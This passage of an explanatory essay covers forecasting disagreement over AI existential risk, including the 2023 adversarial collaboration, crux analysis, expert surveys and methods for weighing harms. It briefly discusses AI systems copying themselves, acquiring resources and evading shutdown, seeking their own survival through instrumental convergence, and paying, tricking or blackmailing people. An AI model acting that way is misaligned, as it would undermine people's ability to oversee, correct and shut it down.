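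The estimate also depends on whether the chain lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a participant who noticed that skeptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go wrong, while worried people multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go right. Six steps that are each 80% likely have a combined probability of 26%, so the probability of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires all six and 74% if survival does.

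One skeptic in the project answered a series of questions by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that break the danger from power-seeking AI into steps. Multiplying the answers gave about a hundredth of the 0.2% that the skeptic had forecast directly. The skeptic admitted keeping the direct forecast high, partly because they disliked answering zero, and halved it. A mismatch like this is a reason to recheck both numbers, though it doesn't show which one is wrong.

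### Value of information

Value of information measures how much someone should expect to learn from the answer to a question. It takes into account both how far the answer would move them and how likely each answer is. Call the main question U (for "ultimate") and the possible crux C. Then:

value of information = P(C) · KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬C) · KL(P(U|¬C) ‖ P(U))

The symbol ¬C means that C doesn't happen. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no question with probabilities p and q, it is:

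KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Log scoring grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If p is the right probability, the KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is how many points a forecaster should expect to lose by saying q instead.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. They think there is a 35% chance that an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe will rise to 28%; otherwise, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of learning whether it happens is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. The value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen is 0.217, so the 2030 question provides about 2% of the most they could learn.

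That maximum is much smaller for people who are already nearly certain. It is about 0.24 for someone at 25% and about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, so Rosenberg and colleagues mostly compare cruxes by the percentage of the maximum each one reaches.

A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can't also see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. During a call, one skeptic said there was perhaps a 50% chance that the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized that their forecast must already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

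### Alice and Bob

Value of discrimination measures how much an answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding the KL divergence in both directions. For two probabilities, p and q, this simplifies to:

disagreement = (p − q) × log(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

In other words, it multiplies the difference between the two probabilities by the number of orders of magnitude between their odds.

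The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

value of discrimination = D(now) − [P(C) · D(if C) + P(¬C) · D(if ¬C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
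| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of doom | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of doom with AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of doom without AGI | 60% | 0.4% |

Their disagreement now is (0.60 − 0.01) × 2.17, or about 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will say 60% and the disagreement will be zero. If it doesn't, Alice will still say 60%, Bob will drop to 0.4%, and the disagreement will grow to about 1.53. The formula uses a single probability of AGI, the geometric mean of Alice's odds and Bob's, which comes to 50%. The expected disagreement is then half of 1.53, or 0.77, which is about 0.52, or two-fifths, less than it is now.

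But neither of them believes the 50%. By Alice's own probabilities the disagreement will almost certainly vanish, and by Bob's it will almost certainly grow. The 0.52 is a compromise that is useful for ranking questions but doesn't match what either person expects. For some questions the value is negative, which means the answer is expected to widen the disagreement.

### Two months of argument

The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration worked from April 1 to May 31, 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a one-on-one call with someone from the other side. On each call, both people had to summarize the other's view before looking for cruxes. The skeptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

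The skeptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, explained that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and news may have narrowed the gap more than argument did.

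People also differed widely within each group, which the medians don't show. By the end, the skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The highest skeptic estimate was less than half a percentage point below the lowest estimate in the concerned group, but 20,000 times the lowest skeptic estimate.

Some forecasters changed their estimates because they reread the question. A collapse counted as an existential catastrophe if it began before 2100 and kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. One skeptic started at 0.1%, focusing mostly on the million-year condition. They raised this to 0.3% after realizing that a disaster this century would count even if the last people died in 2220. Before a later call, they lowered it to 0.2% after working out that world output below $1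 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of the population. They also had other reasons for both changes, including the fears of prominent AI developers.

The definition of existential catastrophe also affected the concerned group. One participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over and people survive, at least for a while. The new forecast is hardly more optimistic, since the definition doesn't count those futures as existential catastrophes.

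### The best crux they found

Participants and organizers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. They forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. The forecasts in the table are for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and each figure is a separate median. Alignment researchers work on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

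| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Concerned forecast if yes / no | Skeptics' forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
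| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question in the top row brought the two sides together more than any other. The question is whether METR (then named ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities by the end of 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If testers find the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. If they don't, Blake would be just under 0.20% and Yael would drop to 19.4%.

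A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. They are likely to converge only because the pooled chance of a positive finding is 22%, and without one Yael becomes less worried. On the logarithmic measure, the expected reduction is 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to percentage points by taking 5.35% off the original gap of 22.7 points, which leaves 21.5. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7, so by either method, resolving the crux should narrow the gap by about one point.

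Even that point depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what testers will find. Yael gives a positive finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gives it 15%. If Blake had also given it 31.5%, the expected gap in percentage points wouldn't have shrunk, because Yael's 22.9% already averages over both results.

In 2030, people could disagree about what the wording means. "Evading shutdown" could mean renting computers from several cloud companies, so that when one copy stops, another starts. It could also mean breaking into a guarded data center and hiding there, which is much harder. A skeptic may imagine the easy version and be unconcerned, while a worried person imagines the hard one.

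Evidence may still matter even though five percent is a small share. The questions had to have answers by 2030, while the forecasts ran to 2100, and a skeptic who starts at 0.1% can't expect to move far. If an easily checked question could settle the disagreement, it probably would have done so already. Nobody forecast what they would believe if several surprising things happened together, and because many of the cruxes overlap, twenty of them would not necessarily close the whole gap.

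Some pairs had much better cruxes. For Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, and Riley, at 30%, the METR question should remove 23% of the disagreement. That question, in either its ten-minute or its one-hour version, was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. It made no difference for many other pairs and increased the disagreement for a few. Two people who want to settle a dispute will probably do better to look for their own crux than to use one based on the group medians.

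### When people disagree about what the evidence would mean

Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group said their forecast wouldn't change if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required testing before companies deploy AI systems.

The concerned group put the chance that world output jumps by at least 15% in a year by 2070 at 43%, and the skeptics put it at 2%. Every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. But assuming that the jump would happen didn't move participants in a consistent direction. Ten of the 22 became more worried about catastrophe, eight became less worried and four didn't change. One concerned participant, Vincent, put the chance of catastrophe at 60% with the jump and 14% without it, because AI that can transform an economy is powerful enough to be dangerous. Another, Stella,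 put it at 1% with the jump and 20% without it, having noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Stella reasoned that growth that fast would therefore show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

People can also misjudge how they would react. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused two increasingly destructive disasters by 2030. When the group spent an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting forecast. Concerned participants also mostly expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, but several lowered their forecasts substantially that same spring because policymakers had begun to take notice.

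With only 11 people in each group, most of the rankings could easily have come out differently. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants at random, the growth question and the one about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the skeptics, only the question about superforecasters stood out at all clearly.

### Which of the 2030 questions have moved

The most progress has been on the mathematics question, which asks whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, any of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or any of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The skeptics had considered AI solving one of these problems twice as likely as the concerned group had, even though the skeptics were less worried about AI.

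Participants forecast that the proof would hardly change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's would fall slightly.

The two groups also gave probabilities of 65% and 70% that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. AI systems now write much longer programs, though "reliably" and "without a bug" are demanding conditions. Another question was whether investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level. Such a fall would have reassured both groups, but companies now spend far more than they did in 2021.

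Regulation has changed less clearly. The US government's June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models was a serious intervention, but the questions about regulation required at least four or five of 12 listed policies.

Most of the questions that participants found more informative will take longer to answer. The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and the one about superforecasters depends on a survey that year. A group that is right about AI in 2030 may still be wrong about 2100.

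### The size of the gap depends on the outcome

The collaboration is best known for the gap between 20% and 0.12%, but participants also forecast other outcomes.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
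| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The top two rows let us split the 167-fold gap into two steps. The groups' probabilities that AI will kill most of humanity differ 32-fold. Dividing each group's figure for existential catastrophe by its figure for mass death suggests that the concerned group thinks about 63% of such disasters would be existential catastrophes, while the skeptics think about 12% would, which adds a fivefold difference. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gap comes from disagreement about whether the disaster will happen, and one-third from disagreement about how severe it would be. The split is rough because it uses group medians and assumes that every existential catastrophe begins with mass death.

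The six bad outcomes in the lower rows vary a great deal in severity. Three are kinds of extinction: people bring it about with AI, AI brings it about on purpose, or AI causes it by accident. In another, the population falls by more than half. In the last two, the median country's average rating of its own life falls below 4 out of 10, either because people misuse AI or because AI makes life worse without anyone intending it. (The median country in the years before the study, Bolivia, scored 5.7.)

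The two groups see different harms as most likely by 2100. If we add up the medians for each outcome, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the skeptics', while low well-being makes up about 86% of the skeptics' total. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about both low well-being outcomes (4% and 2.5%, against 2% and 1%), so a survey that asked only about those outcomes would have labeled the skeptics as the concerned group and the concerned group as the skeptics.

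Both groups think it fairly likely that AI will do something terrible within 1,000 years (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics), but they differ on when. The concerned group expects nearly all of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics gave 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. Participants didn't divide the later centuries by type of outcome, so the skeptics' 30% may be mostly misery and the concerned group's 40% mostly extinction. It is also doubtful that anyone can forecast the year 3000.

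### Timing, goals and the human response

Timing explains much of the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Someone who expects a danger in 2450 can believe it is real and still give it a very low probability by 2100.

Both groups expected powerful AI. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will surpass human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long it would take to get from there to AI being in charge. Skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks would be hard to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars, and that AI would need good robots to gain power over the physical world. They also gave a 20% chance that people would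 develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Some concerned participants replied that an AI system could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it, and that AI would speed up its own development.

People who agreed on a timetable would still disagree widely, as they did in the Persuasion Tournament. Part of the remaining disagreement seems to be about what goals AI systems would have. Many concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Humans could be an obstacle to either. Skeptics accepted that this could happen but saw no reason to think it likely, and some argued that violence and deception are inefficient ways to achieve goals. One skeptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction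 at 15%, and thought some other skeptics would find that high.

The groups also disagreed about how people would respond. Skeptics expected AI to cause visible trouble first, and people to react by restricting it or shutting it down. Concerned participants thought competition would make companies and governments careless. There is better evidence for this explanation of the disagreement than for most of the others, because all three people who cited the response to GPT-4 lowered their forecasts during the project. If governments respond strongly in the next few years, other concerned people may lower theirs too.

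### Trust in theory and in peers

Both sides understood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best points largely matched the other's own list. But hearing those arguments had changed few minds, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the groups differ in what they accept as evidence.

One of the clearest signs comes from a question about whether researchers will find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If researchers found one, the median concerned participant would cut their forecast from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Skeptics said they would be more impressed by a demonstration, such as an AI system actually evading shutdown. They thought the world was too complicated to predict with a long argument. They started from the observation that big changes usually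 take a long time, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

This explanation is plausible but harder to test than the others. The researchers drew it mainly from discussions among 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The disagreement may also partly reflect temperament or training. Skeptics answered email more promptly and met more of their deadlines, and early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, but nobody measured either trait.

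Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would have changed their minds. The median skeptic would raise their forecast to 1% if superforecasters became worried, but wouldn't change it if alignment researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would respond strongly to the alignment researchers and a little to the superforecasters. Some of this could be conformity. One skeptic doubled a forecast after seeing that most people's were higher, and cited the wisdom of crowds. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants instead reasoned that if people they trust change their minds, those people have probably seen good evidence. In that case the question measures whom someone trusts, and the belief that accounts for the disagreement has not yet been identified.

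### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Perhaps many people are unworried because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, provides some support for this. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control and turn off or as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety.

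Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts.

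These links are real but weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 10% of those invited responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. Field also had each expert read one of four short passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on their views.

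The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence against this explanation. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could state the case for danger well, and still ended at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments might explain why a typical machine-learning researcher isn't worried, but it can't explain a disagreement between people who have studied them.

Kestin and Soares (2026) found in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that new listeners can still change their minds quickly. At the event, held at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another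 13. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
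| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from the 40–60% range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

Newcomers therefore changed their estimates by more percentage points after an hour in a lecture hall than the median participant in the adversarial collaboration did after two months of argument. The two results are compatible, because an argument may have most of its effect the first time someone hears it, and the collaboration's participants had already heard most of the arguments or held settled views about them. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and heard one advocate and a moderator. Some may have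 felt that they ought to give a higher number afterward. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and he and Kestin didn't ask again later, so they don't know whether the change lasted.

Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity alone makes people unworried. Afterward, the less people had known, the higher their estimates tended to be. To find out whether the newcomers were responding to the strength of the case or just to the side they had heard, a skeptic would have to speak to a similar audience for the same 13 minutes.

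## Comparing the badness of different outcomes

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on every factual question and accept a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone this century and a 10% chance that it locks much of the world into permanent authoritarian rule. They can still disagree about which danger matters more. Ana puts extinction first because she counts the people who would never be born. Ben counts only people alive today, so he puts the dictatorship first if it is at least as bad as 82 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues treated such an outcome as equivalent to a million deaths but thought 100 million might be closer. Ben would put extinction first at the lower figure and the dictatorship first at the higher one, and better forecasts of AI won't help him choose between them.

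Health researchers and economists have long needed to compare unlike harms, and they have three main methods for finding out how people weigh them.

### Choosing between two people

In a paired comparison, a respondent reads about two imaginary people with different health problems and says which one is healthier, without having to give a number. Analysts calculate numerical severity scores from how often respondents disagree, usually with a probit model, which assumes that each person's judgment varies randomly around a shared average. If 84% say that blindness is worse than deafness, the model places the two conditions one unit apart, and if 98% say so, about two units apart.

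These units have no natural zero, so researchers also ask questions that link illness to death. For example, one program saves 1,000 people from a fatal illness, and another saves 5,000 people from lifelong blindness. Someone who thinks the two do equal good has given blindness a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. This is a disability weight. Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, use it to add illness and death together:

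DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

A person who lives with a condition weighted 0.2 for 30 years therefore loses 6 DALYs.

The weights depend partly on who answers. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts set the first large collection in 1996, for 483 conditions, and critics objected to the panel's small size. Later versions drew on more than 60,000 members of the public. Weights still differ between countries. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports weights from a survey of 37,318 people, ranging from 0.004 for mild anemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal injury at the neck. About a quarter of them differed more than twofold from the global weights.

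Details in the description of a condition can also affect its weight, as Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) found in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*. The weight for one kind of neck-level spinal injury rose from 0.369 in the previous edition to 0.589. This raised the burden of living with the same injury for twenty years from 7.4 DALYs to 11.8.

Disability weights are weakest in how they compare disability with death. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* got consistent answers when it repeated its paired comparisons, but it took the comparison with death from the global study because earlier web surveys had produced poor answers to such questions. AI harms would raise the same problem, since the hard part is comparing a lost vote or a lost career with a death.

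Paired comparison also fails when the outcomes are too far apart. Nearly everyone agrees that two deaths are worse than one, and that a million deaths are worse than one. Because both pairs get almost 100% agreement, the model can't show that the second gap is vastly larger.

### Trading numbers of people

In a person trade-off, respondents say how many cases of one harm are as bad as a given number of cases of another. If someone thinks preventing 100 deaths is as good as preventing 2,000 cases of long-term unemployment, each case of unemployment has a weight of 0.05 deaths. *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, a 2024 plan for a study of children's health, traces the person trade-off to an older method called "equivalence of numbers".

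Few people can name such a number immediately. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025) first asked respondents to choose between giving 100 people one extra year of healthy life and giving 100 others ten years. It then varied the number of people, narrowing the range step by step, until the respondent found the two programs equally good. Because the first number someone hears can bias their answer toward it, one version of the questionnaire started with the smallest health gain and another with the largest.

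The answer can also reflect a view about fairness. *Trading people versus trading time* reports interviews that asked about the same conditions in two ways. In a time trade-off, respondents compared a friend who would live 50 more years with paraplegia to a friend who would live a shorter time in perfect health. Someone who considers 40 healthy years equal to 50 years with paraplegia gives paraplegia a weight of 0.2. In a person trade-off, the same respondent might refuse to favor people who can walk over people who can't, because everyone has an equal claim to be saved. Both answers can be sincere, but they imply different weights.

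### Paying to avoid a risk

Economists ask people how much they would pay to make a harm less likely, or infer it from what they already pay for safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more.

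Methods based on payment are biased partly because richer people can pay more. Estimates for Europe are about half those for the United States, so these methods can treat the same death as a smaller loss in a poorer country. The way researchers ask the question also affects people's answers. In *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, people who answered with a scroll bar tended to pick the highest amount in the range.

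In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applied the $10 million figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Jones assumed a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years, assumed that spending could eliminate half of it, and calculated that the best annual budget would be 15.8% of GDP. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers this to 8.3%. Because the model multiplies the two, a preferred budget of 8.3% could reflect either a lower estimate of the risk or a lower value placed on life.

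Government spending on rare disasters suggests a much lower value per life. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defense to reduce the chance of a devastating impact by about 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, that comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones's model implies over the same period. The calculation treats some asteroids that would destroy only a city as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving those out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still low.

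US spending doesn't clearly show that Americans care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, because spending reflects beliefs and bargaining as well as values. Chevalier points out that voters may misunderstand very small probabilities, and that each country may hope others will pay.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

When people are asked how bad a harm is, their answers often hardly change if the harm becomes a hundred times larger. In the best-known example, a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what their households would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

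Exxon funded the study while it faced legal claims over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Carson (2012) recounts that Alaska had funded a survey which estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, and that Exxon settled for about that much. If such surveys couldn't measure the size of a harm, companies would have a strong argument against paying damages based on them.

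Critics blamed the design of the questionnaire, which also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so respondents could reasonably have thought all three were small. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson assembled more than 30 tests that used separate groups of respondents and argued that the bird result was not typical of well-designed surveys. The dispute has continued for decades. Whitehead (2024) conceded one mistake in an earlier criticism of Desvousges and two colleagues but maintained that correcting it changed none of the conclusions.

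Carson's side argues more convincingly that people will usually pay at least somewhat more to prevent a larger harm. But the amounts people give in a survey can increase with the size of the harm without being proportional to it. For birds, a less than proportional increase may be sensible, because the first thousand saved might matter most to the species. It is harder to defend for human deaths, at least for someone who thinks each life counts equally.

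Answers about extinction are no closer to being proportional to the number of deaths. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) asked two groups, totaling 1,000 Americans, how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. The control group's median answer was 20%. The other group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which was meant to draw attention to the difference in scale, and its median answer for extinction was 9.5%. The world has about 8,200 times as many people as the city, so anyone who would give top priority to preventing the city's certain destruction should, going by deaths alone, do the same for a 0.012% chance of extinction.

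Even the lower bar didn't significantly change what people wanted to fund. On a scale from −3 (strongly favor current issues such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction), the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64. People may have fairly fixed priorities and produce a probability only when asked for one.

Framing also matters, because people asked about one harm at a time will call almost everything a top priority. In one of the team's surveys, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. In another, where Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

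### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The comparison tests whether someone counts anything beyond the number of deaths. Parfit predicted that most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Measured in deaths, it is 99 times bigger. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old.

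Parfit gave two reasons for caring about the future that human extinction would prevent. A utilitarian would regret the loss of the happiness that people would have had. Someone who sees little value in the sum of happiness might regret the end of science, art and progress toward a just world, because the greatest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead.

A little algebra shows what the answer depends on. Let N be the number of people alive now, F the number who would live later if humanity survives, w the weight of a future life compared with a present one, and r the chance that the survivors of the first war rebuild. Assume that under peace the long future certainly happens, and that without rebuilding it is lost. Then:

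peace versus 99% dead = 0.99N + (1 − r)wF

99% dead versus everyone dead = 0.01N + rwF

The second difference is larger only if (2r − 1)wF exceeds 0.98N. Someone who is certain that the survivors would rebuild will agree with Parfit if all future people together matter about as much as the 8 billion alive now. But someone who thinks rebuilding is no more likely than not will think the first difference is larger however much they value the future, because a war that kills 99% would probably destroy the future too. Two people with the same values can therefore answer Parfit differently if they disagree about how likely the survivors are to rebuild.

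### What people say about the three outcomes

Parfit's prediction went untested for 35 years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They asked people to rank the outcomes, then asked those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst which difference was greater.

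People in the control group read only the three outcomes. A second group read a version in which the victims were zebras, and a third read one in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A fourth group read a reminder that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and have a long future. A fifth read that if humanity survived, it would recover and live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

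The table gives the share in each group who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater. The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version | Britons | Americans | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
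| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good, long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The zebra result suggests that sympathy for the victims draws attention to immediate deaths. The evidence from sterilization is weaker because the American increase was not quite statistically significant.

Schubert concluded in a 2019 blog post about the experiments that the public's views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable. The reminder's effect is consistent with this, since it more than doubled the British share while telling people little they couldn't have worked out themselves. The version with a very good future is different, because it tells people that recovery is certain (r = 1 in the algebra above) and that the future will be long and happy (a large wF). Its readers may have had much the same values as the control group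 and applied them to different facts.

The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which was about a third of the Oxford control group. Some of them may have thought that surviving in the ruins would be worse than extinction. A person who says the second difference is greater might think it twice as great or a million times as great, and these views would lead to vastly different estimates of expected harm.

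### People who don't exist yet

Some people give future lives no weight. They may accept what Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, called the Narrow Telic Principle, which holds that one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. If everyone chose to live for a thousand years and have no children, human history would end, but on this principle nothing bad would have happened. Violent extinction would still be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed.

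Parfit's main objection is a case about a woman named Clare. If she conceives now, her child will die of a disease at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet having the first child isn't worse for that child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would be worth living. The principle therefore can't explain why she should wait.

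This is a strong argument against the principle, but it doesn't show that extinction is bad because of the people who would never be born. Clare has one child either way, while extinction changes how many people ever live. Parfit acknowledged that cases where the number of people changes raise the hardest questions. In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, Americans were on average close to neutral about whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

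Even a small weight on future people can matter more than a large change in a forecast. When Jones added one future generation as large as the present population, the best budget for reducing extinction risk rose from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% instead raised the budget only to 23.2%.

Discounting gives future harms less weight the further off they are. At a rate of d per year, a harm in t years counts for 1 ÷ (1 + d)ᵗ of what it would count for today. A death in 100 years counts for 37% of a death now at a 1% rate, 5% at a 3% rate and less than 1% at a 5% rate. With a constant population and a 1% rate, Parfit's billion years count for about as much as 100 years at today's weight, and so does an endless future.

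People can support the same discount rate for different reasons. One person may care less about later generations, which is a value judgment. Another may care about all generations equally but think there is a 1% chance each year that humanity ends, which is a forecast. Economists also discount money because people will probably be richer later, so an extra dollar will help them less, but that doesn't by itself make a later death less bad.

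The discount rate matters most for distant harms. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated that a planner acting for society would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction by AI. The discount rate affected this result much less than it affected the result for extinction a century away. If two people both expect a catastrophe within ten years but disagree about how bad it would be, the disagreement probably doesn't come from how they discount the deaths it would cause.

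### Dollars per death in published thresholds

Definitions of serious AI harm often give both a number of deaths and a dollar amount of damage. Dividing the damage by the number of deaths gives an implied price per death. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's question about major harm events, California's SB 53, and the top level of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi scale.

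| Source | Damage | People | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
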